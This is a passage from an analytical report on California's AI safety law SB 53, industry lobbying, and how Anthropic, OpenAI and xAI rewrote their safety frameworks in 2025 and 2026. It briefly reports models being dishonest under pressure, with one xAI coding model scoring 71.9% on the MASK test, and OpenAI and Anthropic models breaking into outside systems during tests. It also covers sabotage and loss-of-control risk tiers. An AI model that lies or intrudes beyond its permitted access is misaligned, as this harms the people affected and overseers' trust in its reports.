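The groups objected to sending the Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months. They thought this was too frequent, and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries unless the state protected them extremely well. They also disliked having to justify redactions in published documents, and would have preferred a rule exempting trade secrets and other confidential information from disclosure.

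Wiener's text already dealt with much of this through its flexible schedule and confidential summaries. The office must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A company can keep its explanation of a redaction general enough to protect the secret. Without that explanation, readers could not tell whether a company was hiding a security weakness or an embarrassing test result.

The groups quoted a Working Group passage that only weakly supports their position. In it, the Working Group recommends care in disclosing specific details of concrete vulnerabilities, with advance notice to the people who can fix them, but accepts that companies can publish general details about risks without harming security. Giving a state agency a confidential summary is very different from publishing a vulnerability. Theft remains a risk because one office will hold sensitive information from several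 of the world's most valuable AI companies. That is a reason to fund the office's security properly, which the Legislature had not yet been asked to do in detail.

#### Whistleblowers

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that existing law protected AI workers and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They cited section 6310 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They also called the new test, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, too subjective for research, where experts may sincerely disagree about what is risky.

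The laws they cited leave a gap. Rules about working conditions are a poor fit, because a model that helps a customer make a weapon endangers the public but may not endanger the developer's own employees. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers fraud at publicly traded companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. The general law on reporting violations is more useful, particularly now that breaking a framework is itself a violation, but it does not clearly help an employee who sees a catastrophic danger that the framework fails to mention.

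The complaint about subjectivity has some merit. An employee can only guess how a court would read "substantial", and a cautious one may keep quiet. But that is a reason to make the rule clearer or broader. The groups wanted to leave the law as it was, which would have given that employee less protection.

#### Penalties and the right to cure

The groups also thought that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that 15 days was too short to establish all the facts about an incident. They asked for a right to cure, which would give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation and avoid a penalty.

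The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million, so a court would be unlikely to impose the full amount for a missing web link. Developers have 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours under New York's proposal. The report only has to give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer can amend it as it learns more.

However, the groups had a reasonable case on late documents. Wiener could have kept July's 30-day grace period for first offences without reducing safety much.

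A general right to cure, by contrast, would in effect let every company commit a first violation without penalty, and it would make the duty to follow a framework weakest at release, when that duty matters most. For example, a company might release a model on 1 March without the weapons tests that its framework requires, and the Attorney General might discover this and notify the company on 1 April. With 60 days to cure, the company could finish the tests on 31 May and pay nothing, after the public had been exposed to an untested model for three months.

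### The groups that opposed the bill outright

Five organisations registered outright opposition: the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments, but the Chamber of Progress remained opposed. It called the bill "sweeping restrictions" that would have a chilling effect, according to IAPP, and joined CCIA in urging Newsom to veto it.

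SB 53 does not forbid companies to build or release anything, so "restrictions" is an odd word for it. A more careful objection would have been that the law discourages companies from making precise promises. This is a real weakness, but the trade groups did not make it one of their main arguments. Doing so would have been awkward, because it would have meant predicting that their own members would weaken their frameworks.

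CCIA went further than the joint letter, which asked only for amendments, and demanded a veto. StateScoop explained that the bill would become law even without Newsom's signature unless he vetoed it by 12 October. After he signed it, CCIA (2025) listed SB 53 alongside another bill, AB 853, in a statement on 13 October and said it remained concerned about the cumulative impact of the year's technology bills on innovation.

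Ahmad Thomas, chief executive of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, told KQED on the day of the signing that the group would keep working with Newsom and legislators so that new rules did not place undue burdens on innovative companies, but he did not attack the law itself.

nomadsvagabonds suggested that companies opposing light rules were misjudging their own interests, and quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had told Congress that an accident in a legal vacuum could bring extreme over-regulation. His warning is plausible, but it may not persuade a trade group whose members worry about this year's costs and think a catastrophe unlikely.

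### Why the sponsors and their allies welcomed Anthropic's support

The endorsement gave the bill's sponsors an answer to the claim that safety rules and a successful AI industry could not coexist. OODA Loop's news brief *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement "a rare and major win" while the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress were lobbying against the bill. After the signing, Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, one of the sponsors, said that California had shown it could lead on AI safety without stifling progress. Her colleague Sunny Gandhi called the law's passage a win for the whole AI industry.

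On 24 September, Encode (2025) and a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups sent Newsom a letter that compared AI with social media. They wrote that policymakers had failed fifteen years earlier to foresee the harm social media would do to young people, and that the companies behind it were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They asked him to approve a "trust but verify" approach, a phrase from his own Working Group's report.

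The coalition wrote that children might be safer if "basic guardrails like this" had existed when social media began. The comparison was good politics, since many signatories had spent years campaigning about children and social media, but it describes SB 53 less well, because the act covers only single, catastrophic incidents. A similar law in 2010 would have required social media companies to publish plans for disasters on that scale, but it would not have covered depression, bullying and addiction spread over millions of teenagers. The comparison is stronger on timing, because rules are easier to write before an industry has settled into its habits.

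The committee's list of the bill's supporters includes AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, children's groups such as Common Sense Media, and the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California, another supporter, told Lima-Strong that the law was a victory for a growing movement to hold Big Tech chief executives accountable.

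Labour groups also supported the bill, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a regional council of ironworkers. The committee printed no statement of their reasons, but unions represent workers who might need the bill's whistleblower protections, and labour organisations get three of the 14 seats on the consortium that is to plan CalCompute. The consortium's recommendations must explain how the cluster could give priority to employing the existing public sector workforce. The University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute, supported the bill too. Some of the bill's supporters therefore had no particular stake in safety frameworks, which probably made it harder to portray SB 53 as the project of a small group worried about distant catastrophes.

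### What disappointed the advocates who wanted more

Brundage supported the law as "a step forward" but said that real transparency in reporting, stronger minimum risk thresholds, and technically robust third-party evaluations were still missing. Fortune (2025) also reported that he considered the penalties relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

His request for minimum thresholds addresses the largest gap between SB 53 and the company policies it builds on, since the law leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. A state minimum would apply to every developer, but it would also bring back the problem that had troubled Amodei about SB 1047, because legislators would have to choose the level while the science of testing was still immature. A minimum that required developers to treat an inconclusive result as a positive one, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4, might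 avoid the worst of this problem because the state would not have to choose a particular test or score.

The other main regret was the loss of the independent audits, which nomadsvagabonds called unfortunate. The committee's staff pointed out that the audits had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and described the bill's enforcement as much more lenient than SB 1047's. The complaint is strong because the state now depends mostly on the companies to learn whether they have kept their promises.

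The harshest analysis, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, described a shift from mandatory testing to voluntary disclosure after a year of intense lobbying. But the disclosure is not voluntary, because the Attorney General can enforce it. The industry did gain a lot in September, including lower maximum penalties and less detail in frameworks, but it did not get everything. OpenAI failed to have its other commitments counted as compliance, CalChamber and its allies did not get a right to cure, and CCIA did not get the veto it wanted.

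The advocates' concessions most likely secured Newsom's signature, and perhaps the mild reactions of OpenAI and Meta. Most of the trade groups still opposed the bill, and legislators did not need persuading, since the committee had approved the version with audits by 10 votes to 0. If Newsom would have signed the July version, the advocates conceded more than they needed to, but nobody outside his office knows whether he would have.

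### Complaints about Anthropic, and the case for leaving it to Congress

In October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge fits SB 53 poorly because the law spares the startups that a dominant company would want to burden, though it may have burdened Anthropic less than large rivals that disclosed less. Anthropic was also accused of weakening stronger bills. That complaint has better support for SB 1047, which legislators amended at Anthropic's suggestion, than for SB 53, where there is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for the September cuts.

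Sceptics of state regulation had different objections. Villpress cited the policy writer Dean Ball among the experts who considered SB 53 more modest than earlier AI safety bills. That judgement concerns the law's contents, so someone who thought SB 1047 reckless could accept SB 53. McCune objected mostly to the state making such a law at all, which a more modest bill could not resolve.

Anthropic agreed with McCune that a federal standard would be better, but they differed about what California should do in the meantime. Clark said that in the absence of a federal standard, SB 53 offered "a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored". McCune welcomed recent talks in the House and Senate about a national standard and hinted that more was coming. His position would be easier to accept if Congress had been close to passing comparably strong rules. Without such rules, a ban on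 state laws would have left the companies' safety frameworks as voluntary as they had been in 2023. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the Center for AI Safety reported that Senator Ted Cruz had revived the idea of blocking state AI laws in a new proposal.

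## Anthropic's compliance framework and the rewriting of its scaling policy, December 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Legislators had based the framework duty on voluntary policies like the RSP, so Anthropic could have used the RSP as its legal document, but it wrote a separate one and left the RSP outside the law. Less than ten weeks later, it rewrote the RSP and dropped the promise to hold back any model that it could not make safe enough.

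### What the FCF covers

According to Anthropic, the FCF explains how the company assesses and reduces three kinds of risk from its frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage or loss of control by the AI itself. It covers the tiers Anthropic uses to grade a model's abilities in these areas, its approach to mitigations, the protection of model weights, and the response to safety incidents. These subjects match four of the ten topics in SB 53. Anthropic's announcement did not describe how the FCF handles the other six, which include internal governance and the use of models inside the company.

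By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, listed a fourth risk in the FCF, harmful manipulation. The category was probably there from the start. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reprints the FCF's changelog, and the entry for 2 March 2026 refers to "all four systemic risk categories". "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks. Anthropic has said that the FCF serves other regulations besides SB 53, so it seems to have written one document for California and Europe. That slightly weakens the complaint that state laws would burden companies with separate paperwork.

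The changelog also shows that Anthropic treats automated AI research as the second tier of sabotage and loss of control. The table compares the risks in the FCF with those in the RSP before and after the rewrite.

| Risk | RSP 2.2, May 2025 | FCF | RSP 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tiers | Two thresholds |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Same two thresholds | Covered | Removed |
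| Cyberattacks | Under investigation, no threshold | Tiers | Not covered |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One tier of sabotage and loss of control | One threshold |
| Sabotage by AI | Only as part of the research threshold | Tiers | Its own threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Tiers | Not covered |

The row on cyberattacks is the best evidence that regulation changed what Anthropic promised. The RSP never had a threshold for cyberattacks, but SB 53 and the EU's code both cover them, and Anthropic then included tiers for them in the compliance framework, which it has to follow.

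SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Outsiders will therefore struggle to check whether Anthropic follows its commitments.

### One document for the law and one for best practice

In its December post, Anthropic said that the FCF would be its compliance framework and that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The RSP would describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three months earlier, it had used the RSP as its example of the practices the bill would formalise.

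Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, gave a further reason for the split. The company wrote that it wanted to keep the RSP focused on the most severe dangers and would meet other legal requirements through separate documents. The RSP and the compliance framework also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the RSP, the term refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but might not be one under the RSP.

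A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic keep making precise, ambitious promises without the legal risk that SB 53 would otherwise attach to them, but the state cannot enforce those promises. For example, the RSP still requires a third party to review each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Skipping the review would break the law only if the FCF promised one too.

The Attorney General might argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework, because SB 53 defines such a framework by its contents and much of the RSP fits the definition. Anthropic would answer that it has supplied the framework the law requires, and that the RSP expressly leaves statutory definitions to other documents. Anthropic's argument looks stronger.

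Although the RSP is voluntary, the Attorney General could sue under SB 53's ban on false statements if Anthropic published an RSP report that knowingly understated a catastrophic risk.

### What version 3.0 of the RSP changed

Version 3.0 replaced most of the RSP's if-then commitments, which tied each capability threshold to required safeguards, with a table. One column lists the mitigations Anthropic plans regardless of what other companies do. Another lists the mitigations it thinks the whole industry needs, which it calls recommendations and says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

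For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, the two columns differ widely. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share what it learned with policymakers. Under the industry column, developers would have to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Meeting that requirement would probably take Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protection against theft by state-level attackers, which goes beyond ASL-3.

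In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the new version no longer describes the policy as a commitment to hold back dangerous models until safeguards are ready, so it no longer implies a pause. They said Anthropic had weakened its promises about future protections, but stressed that it had not lowered any already in place.

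The rewrite also removed the lower of the two thresholds for automated AI research, and with it the duty to write an affirmative case on misaligned goals. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. The same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised to do for every later model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did part of the work that the threshold would have required, but removed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

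In exchange, version 3.0 added two kinds of public document.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal model that it thinks poses significant extra risk. A system card mostly describes what a model can do and how the company tested it. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also judge the overall danger and explain why it went ahead. If that decision rests partly on how little risk the company adds to what rivals are already causing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if both a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

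The **Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to start "moonshot" research into unusual ways of protecting model weights. Another was to record all critical AI development work inside the company and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble from staff or the models. Anthropic will report on its progress, but it calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It may change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

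When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it had drawn the idea of public but nonbinding goals from the transparency laws it had been supporting. SB 53 grew out of policies like the RSP, and the rewrite made the RSP more like SB 53, with fewer fixed consequences and more disclosure. Williams and Freund thought Risk Reports were broadly similar in content to the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, but those summaries go confidentially to a state office, while Risk Reports are public.

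### Why Anthropic said it had to change

Anthropic said that the old policy had pushed it to build better defences against misuse, that the ASL-3 safeguards had turned out to be affordable, and that rivals had adopted similar frameworks. It also cited SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code as evidence that governments were taking up the idea. It then gave three reasons why the old design would not work for more dangerous models.

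Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold in its scaling policy, this would serve as a public warning and persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. They did well enough on most quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

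Politics had also moved against regulation. Anthropic wrote that governments were putting competitiveness first and that safety had made little progress at the federal level.

Finally, some safeguards were more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that said Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 weakly enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

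The main argument in the policy itself is about collective action. If careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

An example with invented figures shows the strength of this argument and its limits. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe is 0.1% if nobody releases a model with a certain ability, and 2% once two companies have released one. A third company's release raises it only to 2.1%, so that company can truthfully say holding back would make almost no difference. But the other two can say the same, and the risk ends up 21 times higher than if all three had waited. An agreement or law that bound all of them would solve the problem, and Anthropic says it wants one.

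The argument works only for a company whose rivals have already gone ahead or are about to, so the first company to release such a model cannot use it. Anthropic also admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped its promise in advance because it expected to need to.

SB 53 does nothing about this problem. It protects disclosure from competitive pressure, but competition can still wear down the safeguards themselves.

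### What critics and defenders said

Williams and Freund wrote that they first reacted rather negatively but became more positive as they studied the changes. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have meant openly breaking a well-known promise. Anthropic would attract much less attention by describing the risk as unacceptable in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat and leave out the new reports.

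They were not more alarmed because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the promise had always been conditional. The first RSP, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version replaced this with the broader clause about rivals that was still in version 2.2. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

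In their view Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind when the time came, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping the promise openly to keeping one the company would not honour. The escape clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small when it was not.

Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to keep the promise until a rival's actions forced it to reconsider. Until then, the promise would have made a risky release more embarrassing, and if Anthropic had later abandoned it, the company could have cited a real case in its published reasons. The best reply is that the old design gave Anthropic a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a costly pause. Risk Reports reduce this motive because they are due on a schedule whatever the tests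 show, but Anthropic could have added them without removing the promise.

Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the new version on the forum LessWrong, were angrier. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and had invited the commenter to hold it accountable. Another thought that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Others argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One was surprised that so few people mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially if the company went public. This financial interest is a good reason not to rely on the company's own judgement of when a pause would cost too much, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

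One defender of the change replied that people should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal, and that there was little specific evidence of who had promised what to whom. Another said that the policies had always depended on becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely, so version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. The second argument is partly right, because although SB 53 made the part of the RSP about publishing a framework law, no law did the same for the part about stopping.

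The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, praised Anthropic for its comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits, but recommended that the company reverse changes made in version 3.0. It found that all the leading companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

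### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it made explicit that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, which it said had also been true under version 3.0. This does not oblige the company to pause, so it does not restore any commitment that the company had removed. Anthropic also reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

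Version 3.2, from 29 April, strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, approve or reject the reviewers the company picks, and expect regular briefings. It no longer has to wait until a model counts as highly capable.

The revisions to the thresholds are harder to judge. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two tests, and a model has to meet only one of them:

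- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress runs at double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times better in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to see roughly that gain in a single year.

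Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the second test harder to meet. The rate now has to be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, so if the expected gain were ninefold a year but the fastest past gain had been twelvefold, the trigger would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. The wording also changed from whether the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, in version 3.1, to whether this "seems likely", in version 3.4. The change matters for oversight because this threshold is also meant to define the highly capable models for which outside review can become compulsory.

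Version 3.3, from 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced expert team make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the current text, the model must be able to replace scarce human experts. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes would have to be able to do the whole job with the model, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

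The new wording covers more weapons, including those whose effects are only comparable to COVID-19. But it no longer covers a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without being able to replace a missing specialist. Anthropic said that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern". Whether a model can replace a specialist may well be a clearer test than whether its help is "significant". But Anthropic is choosing the definition as its own models get closer to meeting it, and no outsider has to approve the choice.

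### How the legal document followed the voluntary one

Anthropic also revised the FCF three times, each time after a change to the RSP. *Silent Revision* gives the dates and reasons.

| FCF version | What changed | Reason in the changelog | Days since the latest RSP change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories | To align with evolving threat models and capability assessments | 6 |
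| 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for automated research and new chemical or biological weapons | To reflect the threat models better and clarify how the research threshold works | 13 |
| 2, 24 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research | To match version 3.4 of the RSP | 16 |

Anthropic first changed a threshold in its RSP, which it can rewrite freely, and then changed its binding compliance framework to match. In July, the only reason it published for changing the legal threshold was that the voluntary one had changed. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change but sets no standard for how good it must be, so this probably complies. But the explanation tells readers little about why the new threshold is safer or more accurate, and they have to look in the RSP to find out what changed.

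If Anthropic published each entry together with the version it describes, it met the 30-day deadline every time. But *Silent Revision* also found that versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 were no longer available on the portal where Anthropic hosts the FCF. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the tiers Anthropic rewrote in March became stricter or looser. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new text and the reasons for the change, but not to keep the old text online.

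Anthropic is more open about its voluntary policy, the RSP. It lists every version on one page, with marked-up copies showing the changes in most of the later ones.

### Testing the December claim

In the post announcing the FCF, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", once models become more capable or competition intensifies. The sentence refers to "transparency practices" that responsible companies already follow. It is correct if it covers only the publishing of frameworks and system cards, because a large developer that stopped publishing them would break the law. But many readers would have taken "commitments" to include the promises made in the frameworks, and Anthropic dropped the most important promise in its own framework in February. The table traces the parts of that promise through the three documents.

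| Commitment in RSP 2.2 | Sign of it in the FCF | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and to pause if these were not ready | None in Anthropic's summary or the changelog | Dropped |
| ASL-3 safeguards for models that help novices make weapons | Mitigations and weight security, without details in the summary | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined, for models that help state programmes | A threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Stronger safeguards recommended to the industry |
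| An affirmative case on misaligned goals at the lower research threshold | A tier for automated research | Threshold removed, with a "strong argument" recommended to the industry |
| Freedom to lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without them | None in the summary or the changelog | Replaced by a general split between company plans and industry recommendations |

The promise to pause was almost certainly never in the legally binding document. If it had been in the first version of the FCF, removing it would have been a material change, and the changelog records no such removal. The FCF could instead have contained the promise all along, but then Anthropic would be legally bound to do something that, according to the RSP, it cannot promise to do alone. The first version of the FCF would show whether the promise was there, but it is one of the versions missing from the portal.

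The 30-day rule did not apply to the rewriting of the RSP either, because it covers only changes to the frontier AI framework. Anthropic abandoned the promise openly, publishing the new policy and a long explanation on the day the policy took effect, but SB 53 did not require that openness. The company had been less open before SB 53 became law. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported in May 2025 that the RSP's version history page did not explicitly mention a change to the original commitment on ASL-4, although a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it. Anthropic could have handled the February change the same way without breaking SB 53.

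If Anthropic had put the promise in the FCF, the promise would have been enforceable for less than eight weeks. From 1 January 2026, the Attorney General could have sued if Anthropic had released a model without the safeguards it had promised. Anthropic could then have deleted the promise on 24 February, as long as it published the new text and a justification by 26 March. Its announcement would easily have met that requirement.

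The March revision of the FCF is a better example of a quiet change. Anthropic rewrote the risk tiers in every category of its binding document, explained the change in one sentence, and later stopped giving readers access to the earlier text. The Legislature could easily fix this by requiring developers to keep every version of their frameworks online and mark the changes, as Anthropic already does for most recent versions of the RSP.

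## What other developers published and how the law was tested in 2026

Anthropic and xAI both published frameworks for SB 53 before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, with xAI finishing its framework in the last days of December. OpenAI published one on 28 May, after a watchdog group had accused it of breaking the law. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, which raised the question of whether the companies had to report the break-ins to the state.

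### Which companies had to publish

SB 53 does not create a register of covered developers, so outsiders have to estimate how many there are. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But the same article claimed that no existing model came near the threshold of 10^26 operations, which would mean that none of those five was covered unless it had begun training a much larger model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought a few models had already passed the threshold, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI, and that other large developers would soon follow. OpenAI and xAI later wrote frameworks that name the California law, which fits Carnegie's account better.

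METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SB 53 does not require a new document, so each company could rely on its existing policy if that policy covered the ten required topics. METR compiled the list before the law took effect, so the list does not show which document each company now relies on. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind and Meta were among the developers that had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

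OpenAI and xAI each named a document as the one that satisfies California, so their promises are easier to compare.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious use, loss of control | The same four as OpenAI |
| Thresholds | Three tiers for each of three risks | Two numerical limits | None defined |
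| Safeguards | General, with more detail on protecting weights | Filters for a detailed list of weapons topics | Filters, without the list |
| Rule on release | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Models must meet the two limits, with possible exceptions | No release unless the risks are acceptable |

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's law and the EU's code of practice together, as Anthropic's FCF does. It grades models in three tiers. A model reaches the middle tier for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats,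 compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had used almost the same words for the "High" threshold in its voluntary policy, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong.

OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself. It has no tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may handle that risk better than testing beforehand.

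OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but does not tie any particular safeguard to a tier. Its strongest commitment is that if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the state can in effect enforce this commitment. But OpenAI also decides what risk is acceptable, through what it calls a "holistic judgment", and gives no number. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would probably need evidence that OpenAI's own staff had thought the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

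### xAI's two numbers, and their removal

In the framework it wrote for SB 53 in December, xAI (2025) set two limits that a model had to meet before release:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, in an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

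Both limits are loose. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions, each independently of the others, a user who asked 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass the other test.

But a published number is easy to check. Gallagher gave an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published an earlier version of its framework with the same limit on dishonesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thought the risk of losing control was, if anything, greater for such models because they act on their own.

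SB 53 was not yet law, so this was only a broken promise. The same release in January 2026 would have given the Attorney General an unusually simple, though not certain, case. In the December text, xAI also wrote that the benefits of some kinds of release might outweigh the risks a particular test had identified.

By 30 June 2026 both limits were gone. xAI (2026) wrote a longer framework that follows the structure of the EU's code and does not mention California's law. It improves on the December text in some respects. The December text aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing model information, while the new one also lists insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats that xAI's security goal must address. xAI also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. But readers can no longer tell from the framework what test result would stop a release.

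Removing the only two numerical limits is very likely a material modification, which a large developer must justify publicly within 30 days. The June document contains no justification, though xAI could have published one separately by the 30 July deadline.

Some of xAI's new text also closely matches OpenAI's. Both companies say they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk, and the sentence before that is also identical. OpenAI has such tiers, but xAI's document does not define any. xAI may have adapted the framework that OpenAI published a month earlier, or both may have worked from a common source.

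### Whether audits would be enough

Gallagher argued that independent audits would not fix frameworks like these, because an auditor can only check whether a company did what it promised. She thought Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its FCF because the company had designed the framework to be easy to comply with. She said the FCF defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She proposed copying financial reporting, in which an expert body writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

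Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that it may be a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepted that policymakers should not write the technical rules, so she and Ball disagree mainly about whether companies should write them alone. xAI's June framework is good evidence for her side, because an auditor would have little to test in it, whereas the December version had at least two numbers to check.

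### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. The model passed the thresholds on all three sets of cyber tests, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule out that level of ability.

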